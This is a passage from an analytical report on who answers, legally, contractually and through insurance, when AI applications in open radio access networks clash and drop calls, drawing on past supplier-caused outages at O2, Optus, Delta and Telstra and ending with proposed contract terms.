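The directive probably does not cover an operator that only bought other companies' products, so the caller would have to sue the operator for breach of contract or negligence. To prove negligence, the caller has to show that the operator owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

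Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote this as

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If B is smaller, leaving out the precaution is careless. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula.

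Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator could stop the energy saver from cutting power in any cell that has just received users from a neighbour. This would keep each of 10,000 cells at full power for one more hour a day, using an extra 50 watts per cell. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the precaution would cost about 36,500 euros a year. If such clashes would otherwise cause one injury with damages of 1 million euros every ten years, the expected loss is 100,000 euros a year, and by this test an operator that skipped the precaution was careless. If they would cause one such injury every 50 years, the expected loss is 20,000 euros a year, and the operator was not careless to skip it.

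Nobody has published how often such injuries occur on live networks, so a court would probably look at what the operator knew. An operator would have a poor defence if it put energy saving above call quality after its own staff had reported dropped calls, and a much better one if it had tested the two applications together and followed its vendors' instructions. Accepting the platform's default priorities without reading them would not help, since the operator chose to run the applications under them.

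The vendors can be negligent too, for example if vendor A knew of the problem and did not warn its customers. A certifier faces a claim only in narrower circumstances.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that the directive would have introduced a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order the disclosure of technical documents, even before a claimant sued. It would have left the definitions of fault and the duty of care to national law.

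The disclosure power and the presumption would probably have done little for the caller in the example. The disclosure power covered only high-risk AI, which the energy saver and the load balancer probably are not. For other AI, the presumption applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant had to establish fault first. It could have helped a caller prove causation after showing that the operator's priorities were careless, but it wouldn't have helped prove the carelessness. National courts now decide fault and causation under their own rules, so the same dropped call could lead to compensation in one member state and none in another.

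Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission blamed reluctant national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objected that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. This fairly describes the caller's position, though the revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap.

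### The same claim in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In many states, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, which in the example could be a load check before each power cut. Claimants can usually demand more documents from the other side than they can in Europe. For purely financial losses, most states limit businesses to claims under their contracts.

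US federal law gives mobile operators at least as much protection from liability for 911 calls as local telephone companies have in the same state. Many states allow claims only for gross negligence or worse, and Texas extends this protection to makers of equipment and software used for 911 service. An injured caller there could have a weaker claim than one in Germany with the same evidence.

### What insurers cover

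Operators and vendors usually insure against such claims. In the US, general liability policies cover injury and property damage, while professional liability policies, known as errors and omissions (E&O), cover customers' financial losses from faulty work. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions for AI are becoming more common in both.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. State-regulated "admitted" insurers offered no product to replace the lost cover. These figures are weak evidence about telecoms companies in particular, since large operators often negotiate their own policies.

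The ISO wording targets systems that create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An energy saver that calculates a power level probably falls outside it, though an insurer could argue that a power command is a response. A language-model agent that decides which rApps to run is more likely to fall within it, and the exclusion might then apply to the operator's claim even though the two xApps that dropped the call were not generative. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions, and US courts often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly.

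Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over cyber, E&O and third-party claims. An exclusion for all AI would be clearer but could remove cover for most of what a modern RIC does. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest in selling cover, but his warning applies to a network where nearly every control decision may involve some machine learning.

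The German reinsurer Munich Re has also offered specialist insurance since 2018 that pays out when an AI model performs below an agreed level. Such a policy would suit an energy-saving application that cuts electricity use too little. It might pay nothing for the evening's dropped calls, because both applications met their own targets.

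## Who answered for past outages caused by suppliers?

The outages at O2 in 2018, Delta Air Lines in 2024 and Optus in 2025 all began with a supplier's ordinary software or upgrade work. No AI controller caused them, but they are evidence of who is held responsible when a supplier's work fails inside another company's service.

### O2 and Ericsson, December 2018

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in software that the British mobile operator O2 had bought from Ericsson. A certificate is a digital proof of identity with an end date. Ericsson had hardcoded this one into the program, and nobody had told O2 about it. The software keeps track of phones as they move around the network. When it failed, O2's customers lost mobile data and at times could not make calls or receive messages.

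O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours, according to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and 4G was not fully back until 3:12 the next morning. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* put the total at 32 million. Customers of Sky Mobile, giffgaff and Tesco Mobile, which use O2's network, also lost service. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) lists London's transport timetables, some hospital trusts and SoftBank's network in Japan among the other services affected. Tech Monitor (2018) reported an estimate that 11 countries were affected. All the affected operators ran the same two versions of the software, so one supplier's mistake disrupted all their networks at once.

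Within a day, Ericsson named the expired certificate as the main cause. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, apologised "not only to our customers but also to their customers" (IT-Online, 2018). O2's chief executive also apologised.

Ofcom investigated only O2, although it also obtained information from Ericsson. The law at the time required an operator to take all appropriate steps to keep its network available as far as possible. Ofcom repeated that outsourcing does not excuse an operator from this duty, but it cleared O2 in November 2019. O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting the software, and Ofcom considered O2's testing processes robust. Those processes could not have caught a mistake of this kind, and Ofcom did not think any further precaution would have been technically or commercially feasible.

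Ofcom fined nobody, because O2 had met its duty and the duty did not apply to Ericsson. Another operator would find the same defence harder to use, because Ofcom now expects operators to get assurances from suppliers about certificate management and asks operators how they track expiry dates. The defence would also be weak for an operator whose xApps clashed, because such conflicts are well known, whereas Ofcom called O2's fault unprecedented.

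O2 gave its customers goodwill credits and planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. McCaskill (2018), in *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage*, repeated a newspaper's claim that the total bill could reach £100 million. These figures are demands and estimates from the first days after the outage, not payments. Ofcom published a summary of its reasons for not penalising O2, but not the supply contract or the evidence it had collected. It did not mention any payment by Ericsson or explain how the two companies divided the cost.

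### Optus and Nokia, September 2025

Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had outsourced much of the running of its network. Nokia (2018) announced a five-year agreement to manage and maintain key parts of it. The first 15 of 18 firewall upgrades had gone well when Nokia's engineers began the 16th shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025.

This time an engineer took the equipment out of service first, as a precaution. Doing that safely requires redirecting the traffic and then locking the gateway that carries it. Optus's submission to the Australian Senate said that Nokia's staff had chosen an outdated procedure that left out the first step, and that three colleagues had reviewed it without noticing (iTnews, *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*). Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but emergency calls did not.

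For almost 14 hours, about 75 percent of emergency calls through that part of the network failed. The review that Optus later commissioned counted 605 callers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, but Information Age now reports two.

A phone that cannot reach the emergency services through its own operator should switch to another operator's network, but most of the affected phones did not. The only significant difference the review found between Optus and other Australian operators was the setting of a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because one model of Google phone could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other operators use between 150 and 600 seconds. The shorter timer, meant to help emergency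 calls from that model, may therefore have helped to block calls from other phones. Of the three cases, this comes closest to an implicit conflict, since people planning a firewall upgrade had little reason to think about a timer shortened for one phone model. The review did not settle the matter and, as TelSoc reported, called for an urgent investigation of why phones had failed to switch.

Optus's board had commissioned the review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, and published it in December 2025. Schott found at least ten mistakes, and both companies had made some of them:

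- Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose and approved the wrong procedure, as RNZ (2025) reported.
- Some of Optus's core network engineers missed a planning meeting.
- The plan rated the upgrade as having no impact.
- Alerts went off at both companies. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a side effect of the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained theirs, but nobody looked further.
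- Staff monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure.

Schott put the mistakes down to a lack of care and discipline. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway had correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had approved. It also criticises the review for not finding out why Nokia chose that procedure, which dated from 2022. The second objection is stronger, because if neither company knows why its staff picked the wrong document, a promise to be more careful is unlikely to prevent the next mistake. That explanation is the most useful fact the public could learn, and publishing the whole review would not provide it.

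The companies' relationship was part of the problem. Schott described it as transactional and suggested that Optus consider a closer partnership for complex work. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that the review found Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing them.

Optus did most of the answering in public. Its chairman, John Arthur, apologised, and its chief executive, Stephen Rue, had to answer senators' questions about when he learned of the deaths and whom he told first. In May 2026, Optus accepted "full accountability" in a statement that did not mention Nokia (Optus, 2026).

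The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, also pursued only the operator. In July 2026 it took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a penalty of up to A$250,000, so the maximum total is A$251 million. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million for an earlier outage, in November 2023.

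Nokia's main visible loss is future work with Optus. Optus's board decided in May 2025, before the outage, to take network operations back in-house by May 2027, and Rue later sped up the move. According to Information Age, Optus planned financial penalties and possible dismissals for some of its own staff. Optus's May 2026 statement does not mention any compensation from Nokia.

### CrowdStrike and Delta, July 2024

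CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows computers and receives frequent updates. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update. According to the root-cause analysis that CrowdStrike published that August, the update made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not start up to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

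Delta suffered more than any other US airline. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the disruption lasted well into the following week. 2LT, an Australian radio station, reports that the disruption affected 1.4 million passengers. It also reports that Delta estimated its losses at $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel. The chief executives of both companies apologised.

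The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta Air Lines after its 2024 cancellations and classed them as within the airline's control, even though a supplier's update had started them. The department has since ended its investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that the update went out "without staged deployments". CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta had recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it had refused offers of help.

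In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike go ahead (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, which may override a cap on liability. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expected Delta either to lose or to recover no more than a few million dollars under Georgia law. If the limit were $5 million, Delta would recover at most 1 percent of its net loss.

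The two companies also disagree about who controlled the update. According to ch-aviation, Delta says CrowdStrike installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, and CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement gave it permission. An operator that subscribes to an rApp could face the same dispute, since the vendor can change the model at any time. The operator would be in a better position if its contract specified which updates need its approval and how many cells each update may reach on the first day.

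A federal court in Texas dismissed a class action that airline passengers had brought against CrowdStrike, because a federal law on airline deregulation bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike quoted the court as saying that suing the supplier instead of the airline made no difference. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving an opinion. Another judge allowed passengers to sue Delta for refunds, so their remaining route to compensation was a claim against the airline that had sold them the ticket.

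Some companies may have received compensation privately. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer refused to pay for losses from the same outage. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full. If the insurer is right, United ended up much better off than Delta.

### When the supplier had given a warning

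The Australian operator Telstra had a major outage on 8 July 2026 after technicians replaced part of a server that keeps the network's time. The server came back with a date in 2006 because its outdated software misread the GPS week count, which restarts every 1,024 weeks. The wrong date made security certificates invalid, so phones could not make calls or use data. Information Age reports that the outage affected 8.8 million customers. BTW Media reports that 604 emergency calls failed and 58,835 connected, a failure rate of about 1 percent.

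As with O2, the fault lay in a supplier's product. But a Telstra executive told a Senate inquiry that this supplier had warned the company in November 2020 and again in January 2026 (reported by Country News). Telstra had not installed the update. Its technicians had earlier changed the server's set-up without recording it, so the team doing the replacement got an unexpected result despite following the correct procedure. In Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra’s nationwide outage* (2026), Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, blames the company's own priorities. A vendor that tells operators in writing not to run its energy saver alongside a load balancer would have the same advantage as Telstra's supplier, if its warning was clear enough to act on.

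Vodafone UK said much less about its outage of 13 October 2025, when customers lost broadband and mobile data for several hours. It apologised and blamed a non-malicious software issue at a vendor it did not name. That description would fit a faulty rApp or any other software fault, so it doesn't show whether AI played a part. The published findings on O2, Optus and Telstra describe problems with certificates, procedures and clocks, and do not identify an AI controller as a cause. Nokia's 2018 contract with Optus promised "extreme automation and artificial intelligence", but engineers chose the procedure that blocked the emergency calls.

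### Who faced the public, the regulator and the bill

Three famous cases cannot show how often suppliers cause outages, or how companies settle the many smaller ones that never reach the news. The cases come from three countries, and one concerns an airline. Each also began with an identifiable mistake, whereas in the evening example both applications did what their vendors had promised. The cases are therefore better evidence of how authorities and courts treat a supplier whose mistake is known than of what they would do if nobody had clearly made one.

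| | O2, 2018 | Optus, 2025 | Delta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced the public | O2 and Ericsson | Mainly Optus | Delta and CrowdStrike |
| Who faced the regulator | O2, which Ofcom cleared | Optus, which ACMA took to court | Delta |
| Who bore the cost | O2 at first; it sought tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson | Optus, with penalties still to be decided | Delta at first; it sued CrowdStrike |
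| Time to find the cause | About 12 hours to a fix | About 13 hours | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; 18 days to a full report |

Suppliers were most willing to answer publicly when their own product had clearly failed in many places at once, as with Ericsson and CrowdStrike, which could hardly have blamed a single customer. The Optus failure was local, and Optus did most of the apologising although its supplier had also contributed. A clash between two xApps would more closely resemble the Optus case, because it would depend on one operator's choice of applications and settings.

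In all three cases the authority pursued the company that served the public. The wording of the law probably partly explains why the outcomes differed for O2 and Optus. Ofcom asked whether O2 had taken appropriate steps, while the duties that ACMA relies on concern whether the calls got through. The facts also differed, since O2 had no way of knowing about the certificate, while Optus's own staff had helped plan the upgrade and had seen an alert.

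The company that served the customers bore the costs first and had to negotiate with the supplier or sue it to recover them. Ten months after the outage, Delta had won only the right to continue its lawsuit.

O2 took half a day to find the cause of its outage, and Optus took about 13 hours to understand its problem, according to AAP. Each network had only one fault to find, and the one at Optus came from a planned change with a known start time. An xApp that acts every half second would make 86,400 decisions in the 12 hours O2 needed, and the harmful one might look no different from the rest.

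## How can duties be divided in advance?

Delta and CrowdStrike went to court partly over whether Delta had agreed to receive the update that crashed its computers. An operator can settle such questions before installing an application by writing down who may change which settings, who keeps the log, who can stop the application, who must be told of a failure and who pays. Contracts with RIC vendors are rarely public, so the available models for dividing duties come from security research, government guidance and proposals for shared networks.

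### A chart of roles for each risk

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications do little to help divide duties among companies. *Open or not open* (2022) criticized them for leaving the actual security work to the integrator or hardware maker, while Germany's cybersecurity authority wanted more concrete definitions. The ALLIANCE has since tightened its requirements, and the standards bodies ETSI and ATIS published its four main security documents in 2025. But these requirements apply to network elements and interfaces, so an operator still has to decide which company answers for each one.

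Researchers at Virginia Tech propose a chart for this purpose in *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability*. They argue that an operator that moves from one supplier to several can end up with security gaps, because the suppliers may follow different testing frameworks. For each risk, their RASCI chart names who is:

- Responsible, and does the work
- Accountable, and answers for the result
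- Supporting, and helps with the work
- Consulted before decisions
- Informed about them

A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Challenges, Solutions, and Opportunities for Cyber Security in 5G Enabled Networks* (2026), develops such a chart for operators, vendors, standards bodies and testing facilities. It covers six threats: compromised supply chains, compromised base-station components, rogue xApps and rApps, eavesdropping and spoofing, attacks on the systems that build and release software, and intruders who break out of one application's isolated environment into others.

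The table shows how such a chart could assign duties for three of these threats and for the clash in the evening example. The assignments are illustrative and do not come from the Virginia Tech researchers.

| Risk | Responsible | Accountable | Supporting | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised component inside an xApp | Application vendor | Application vendor | Test laboratory | Platform vendor | Operator |
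| Rogue xApp | Platform vendor | Operator | Application vendor | Test laboratory | Other application vendors |
| Intruder moves from one application to others | Platform vendor | Platform vendor | Cloud host | Application vendors | Operator |
| Clash between two sound xApps | Platform vendor | Operator | Both application vendors | Base-station vendor | Test laboratory |

The company best placed to act is responsible, and the company whose decision created the risk is accountable. An application vendor chooses the components it builds in, an operator lets an xApp onto the network, and a platform vendor builds the barriers between applications. In the last row, the operator is accountable because it chose to run the two xApps together, and the platform vendor is responsible because only its platform receives both commands in time to stop one.

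That last row is not a security threat, and none of the dissertation's six categories covers it. The Virginia Tech researchers offer their chart only as a starting point for talks among the companies. A chart like this shows who must answer, but the talks would still have to settle to whom, how soon and with what consequences. Naming one accountable company per row works badly for the evening's dropped calls, which needed decisions by at least four companies.

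### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a broader scheme, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers 16 sectors, including communications, and addresses failures of design and implementation as well as attacks. It could therefore apply when two non-malicious applications conflict.

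The framework gives recommendations to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Developers, for example, should test for failure modes and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Operators should protect their AI systems with strong cybersecurity and be open about how they use AI. Vendor A, vendor B and the company that wrote the arbiter would probably all count as AI developers. No group is specifically for companies whose software decides between other developers' products, so the framework helps little with the hardest part of the evening example.

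The framework has also lost some of its institutional backing. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI Safety and Security Board, which the department had consulted on the framework, with effect from 7 March 2025. The notice did not withdraw the framework, and CISA's *Partner AI Publications*, a web page of the department's cybersecurity agency, still listed it that September. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported at the launch that companies were free to adopt the recommendations or not. A vendor that ignores them therefore breaks no rule, though an operator can copy the framework's headings into a contract.

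### The operator answers for everything

The simplest contract leaves the operator to deal with customers and regulators after any failure and then recover what it can from its suppliers. This matches operators' existing legal duties. Polese and colleagues expect operators to play a bigger part in securing open networks than closed ones, because they choose the components and can vet them. Mavenir's *Evolving 5G Security for the Cloud* (2022) similarly argues that an operator can delegate security controls to a cloud host but stays accountable. Mavenir sells network software to operators, so it has an interest in that view.

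Under this arrangement, an injured caller deals only with the operator, which can pay before anyone has traced the cause. But the operator may recover very little from the vendor, because liability caps limit what a large vendor repays and a start-up may have no money. A vendor that expects to lose little from a failure also has less reason to prevent one.

The operator can improve its position by withholding part of the vendor's annual fee until the vendor has explained any failures that year. If the fee is 300,000 euros, withholding 10 percent gives the operator 30,000 euros to bargain with. That would cover only a small part of a large loss, but it may be enough to get the vendor's engineers to join the investigation.

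### Application vendors answer for what they declare

Each application vendor could declare which parameters its product changes, how far and how often it changes them, and how old the measurements behind a change may be. The vendor would be responsible whenever its product went outside these limits. An investigator could usually check the log to see whether it had, without estimating what caused the failure.

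Several sources support parts of this idea. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group assigns secure design and testing to vendors. Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, find that current guidance is too imprecise about what outside applications may do. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications*, a 2026 preprint, follows an application from its first build to the reversal of a faulty update and sets out what evidence an operator can demand. The O-RAN Alliance (2026) reports that operators' priorities for the year include a security certification programme for O-RAN products. The proposal that a vendor should pay for dropped calls if it exceeds its declaration extends these ideas and does not appear in any of the sources.

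The weakness of declarations is that both applications in the evening example could have stayed within theirs. A cautious vendor would also declare very wide limits. The operator can refuse wide declarations or give applications that make them lower priority at the arbiter. It can also insist on the limits that matter most. For example, if vendor A had declared that its measurements would never be more than one second old, it would have to answer for the evening's power cut, which relied on older measurements.

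This arrangement has a gap when it comes to open-source software. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (Santos, Huff and colleagues, 2024) notes that xApps also come from the open-source community and from operators. There may be nobody willing to sign a declaration for open-source code, so an operator that installs it has to write one and answer for it.

### The platform vendor answers for arbitration

The O-RAN specifications assign conflict mitigation to software, the near-real-time RIC. Making the software's vendor responsible for the results would go further than the specifications do, and the case for it is an inference from how arbiters work. In the evening example, only the arbiter could have received both commands before the power fell, and a vendor that had to pay for bad decisions would have a reason to detect more conflicts.

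A platform vendor that pays for dropped calls but not for wasted electricity would also have a reason to reject most power reductions, so the energy-saving software the operator bought would rarely save energy. The vendor could also object that it did not choose the operator's priorities and cannot know about dependencies that nobody recorded.

A narrower duty meets most of these objections. The platform vendor would answer for applying the operator's written rules, for what the arbiter does when it runs out of time, and for keeping a complete record. The operator would answer for the rules themselves. A monthly count of each application's rejected requests would reveal excessive caution by the arbiter and help show whether it favoured the vendor's own products. The contract would have to ban xApps from bypassing the arbiter by sending commands directly over E2.

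### The parties share losses by a formula

The companies could also agree, before any failure, on the percentage of the damage each would pay. No O-RAN body appears to have proposed this for damage that applications cause, but it is worth considering because failures are hard to attribute. Fixed percentages would spare the companies an expensive dispute that the evidence may not settle.

But fixed shares reduce the incentive to be careful. Suppose vendor A could prevent a joint loss of 100,000 euros by spending 50,000 euros on a better load check. If A bears 20 percent of any loss, the check saves it only 20,000 euros, so A has no financial reason to make the change, even though the group would be 50,000 euros better off.

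The contract can deal with this by requiring the load check, or by shifting the loss to any company that breaks a written limit. The fixed shares would then apply only when every company had kept to the terms.

A formula needs every supplier's consent. Wadud and colleagues cite an analysts' count of more than 50 vendors building commercial xApps and rApps. If each pair of 50 vendors needed its own agreement, there would be 1,225 agreements to sign. An operator avoids this by putting the same terms in each supplier's contract, with a clause that lets the suppliers enforce them against one another.

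### When operators share base stations

In a shared network, the company that is responsible to the caller may not be the one that chose the applications. Operators that share equipment sometimes keep separate spectrum so that each can have different settings for its own carriers. If they also share spectrum, one power setting affects every operator's customers. The owner of the RIC then has a strong influence on whose applications take priority, unless the sharing agreement limits it.

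| Arrangement | Who would normally own the RIC | Whose priorities the arbiter would apply |
|---|---|---|
| One operator hosts the others | The host operator | The host's, unless the agreement gives its guests a say |
| A neutral host runs the cells | The neutral host | The neutral host's, within the service levels it has promised |
| Each operator brings its own RIC | Each operator | Each operator's own, with no common ranking |

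Suppose the dropped emergency call came from a guest operator's customer. The guest would have to explain the failure to its regulator, even though the host chose the energy saver and only the host could switch it off. The guest might have no contract with vendor A and no access to the request log.

O-RAN's design for shared networks lets a guest operator configure its shared resources remotely, independently of the host's strategy. As a result, the two operators can send incompatible commands to the same equipment. *Toward Next Generation Open Radio Access Network* (2021) warns that an attacker could exploit such remote access to hijack the host's network. A guest's permissions therefore need to be as narrow as an xApp's.

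Competition law may limit how much of the log the operators can exchange. In 2022 the European Commission accepted commitments from T-Mobile and O2 in the Czech Republic and the network company CETIN, including one to share only the information the joint network needed. Records of a clash on shared cells should fall within that limit, but an operator's full traffic data might not.

Conflicts between separate RICs are harder to resolve. Suppose one operator's RIC controls the crowded cell and a neutral host's RIC controls the neighbouring cell. The load balancer sends its command to the first RIC and the energy saver to the second, so each arbiter receives only one request, which appears harmless by itself. Wadud and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving such a conflict.

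The architecture helps explain this gap. A single operator could coordinate two near-real-time RICs through the slower controller above them. But Santos and colleagues describe that controller as part of the operator's own management system, so two operators have separate controllers, and neither can override the other. They also report that RIC products communicate with base stations in a compatible way, but that their internal components and xApps are not interoperable. The operators therefore need an agreement for cells along the border. It could set a minimum power level there and require each operator to notify the other before making changes.

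### Smart contracts between operators

Giupponi and Wilhelmi (2021), in *Blockchain-enabled Network Sharing for O-RAN in 5G and Beyond*, propose to automate part of a sharing agreement. In their design, an operator that needs more capacity leases it from another in four steps:

1. The guest picks an offer from a marketplace or starts an auction.
2. Software writes the terms into a smart contract, including the type of resource, the required quality, the duration and the permitted tolerance. It distributes the contract over a private blockchain that only participating operators can join.
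3. The host's management system checks whether it has room. If it does, it starts a virtual base-station function, which the guest configures remotely.
4. The host's RICs monitor whether the service meets the terms.

The companion paper, *On the Performance of Blockchain-enabled RAN-as-a-service in Beyond 5G Networks* (2021), adds a second auction, in which users' phones publish requests for service and operators bid to serve them.

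This approach could fix priorities and service levels between operators quickly, where negotiators might take months. It would be less useful after a failure. The host measures its own performance, so a guest would want its own copy of the measurements. As with the ORACLE ledger, recording a wrong measurement permanently does not correct it. The contract can establish that quality fell below the agreed level, but not whether an energy saver, a load balancer or a crowd was the cause. The application vendors are also not parties to the contract. Giupponi and Wilhelmi assume that both operators have the same coverage and capabilities. Their simulations measured the delay and data traffic involved in setting up a lease, not how well the system resolves disputes.

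### Terms for the evening example

The four allocations can be combined because each suits a different duty. The following terms are one way to do this for the energy saver and the load balancer. All numbers are invented.

| Duty | One operator | Shared cells |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The operator sets the limits and the platform vendor enforces them | The host sets the limits with its guests' consent |
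| Logs | The platform vendor records every request, decision and resulting setting | Each guest receives the entries for cells that served its customers |
| Stop authority | The operator can stop any application and restore earlier settings | A guest can require the host to do so if emergency calls fail |
| Incident notice | A vendor tells the operator within one hour, and the operator tells all suppliers involved within four | The host also tells its guests within one hour |
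| Cost | The operator bears 40 percent, and the platform vendor, vendor A and vendor B bear 20 percent each | The host and the affected guests divide the operator's share |

The main limit is that no application may lower a cell's power for 60 seconds after an application moves users into it. This would have saved the emergency call, because by the end of the minute the energy saver would have had new measurements and would no longer have classified the cell as nearly idle. If full power uses an extra 50 watts, the extra minute costs far less than one cent. A second limit allows the energy saver to lower power by only 1 dB at a time. On its own, this would only have delayed the failure, because the phone had a margin of 2 dB and would have lost its call at the third step. The energy saver therefore also has to check the phones' reported signal levels between steps.

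The platform vendor sends the operator a hash of the log every hour. Unless the two companies collude, this would expose later edits with much less overhead than a shared ledger. The operator also collects the current settings directly from the base stations, which would reveal a command that bypassed the platform.

An application's last setting stays in force after the application is stopped. If the operator had only switched off the energy saver, the neighbouring cell would have remained at half power. The stop procedure therefore restores the power and then resets the load balancer's offset. The power comes first because a phone needs a working connection to move back to the other cell. Restoring both settings makes it harder to learn which change caused the harm, but investigators can test each change separately in a laboratory.

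EU law gives the operator 24 hours to send an early warning about a significant incident, and the one-hour notice leaves it most of that time. Vendors must also warn the operator if their product clashes with another product at a different customer. Each supplier must explain its part in writing within 14 days, even if it will pay nothing.

Suppose a clash costs the operator 800,000 euros in compensation to business customers. A supplier that broke the terms takes over the other suppliers' shares of the loss, while an operator that broke them bears all of it.

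| What the records show | Operator | Platform vendor | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody kept to the terms, but the rules did not cover this clash | €320,000 | €160,000 | €160,000 | €160,000 |
| The arbiter let through a power cut that the waiting rule prohibited | €320,000 | €480,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The energy saver bypassed the arbiter, and vendor A's liability is capped at €300,000 | €500,000 | €0 | €300,000 | €0 |
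| The operator had switched the waiting rule off | €800,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The third row shows how an ordinary cap can undermine the formula. Vendor A owes 480,000 euros but the cap limits its payment to 300,000, so the operator loses 180,000 euros more when vendor A is clearly at fault than when nobody is. The contract therefore needs a cap of at least 480,000 euros for breaches of the written limits, and the operator needs evidence that vendor A has the money or insurance to pay it.

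The formula does not limit what an injured caller can claim. It only settles how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

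## What carries over to AI agents in other shared systems?

The contract terms for the energy saver and the load balancer can be precise because every command is a number that passes through one platform into one company's network. General AI agents, most of them built on language models, answer customers, repair software and fill in web forms, and they can also conflict. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The customer may get two different answers even though each agent does its job.

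### Five features that O-RAN methods depend on

Whether O-RAN's methods would help with the refund agents depends on five features of the system the agents work in. One is typed interfaces, where the message format fixes what kind of value each field can hold.

| Feature | In an O-RAN network | For a general AI agent | O-RAN methods that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | A command names a cell, a parameter and a value | Some tools have fixed formats, but emails and many web forms accept any text | xTRUCE's limits, bargaining over a setting |
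| Known list of settings | Engineers can list every parameter | An agent with a browser can change almost anything a person can | Conflict detection, PACIFISTA, narrow permissions |
| One place to intercept requests | The RIC | A gateway inside one company, at best | Arbiters, complete logs |
| One accountable operator | The company that runs the network | The company that deploys the agent, though agents from several companies may meet | Acceptance tests, stop procedures |
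| Measurable results | KPIs for every cell | Error rates in some systems, but little to measure after a misleading message | Riggio's attribution, PACIFISTA, ACCoRD |

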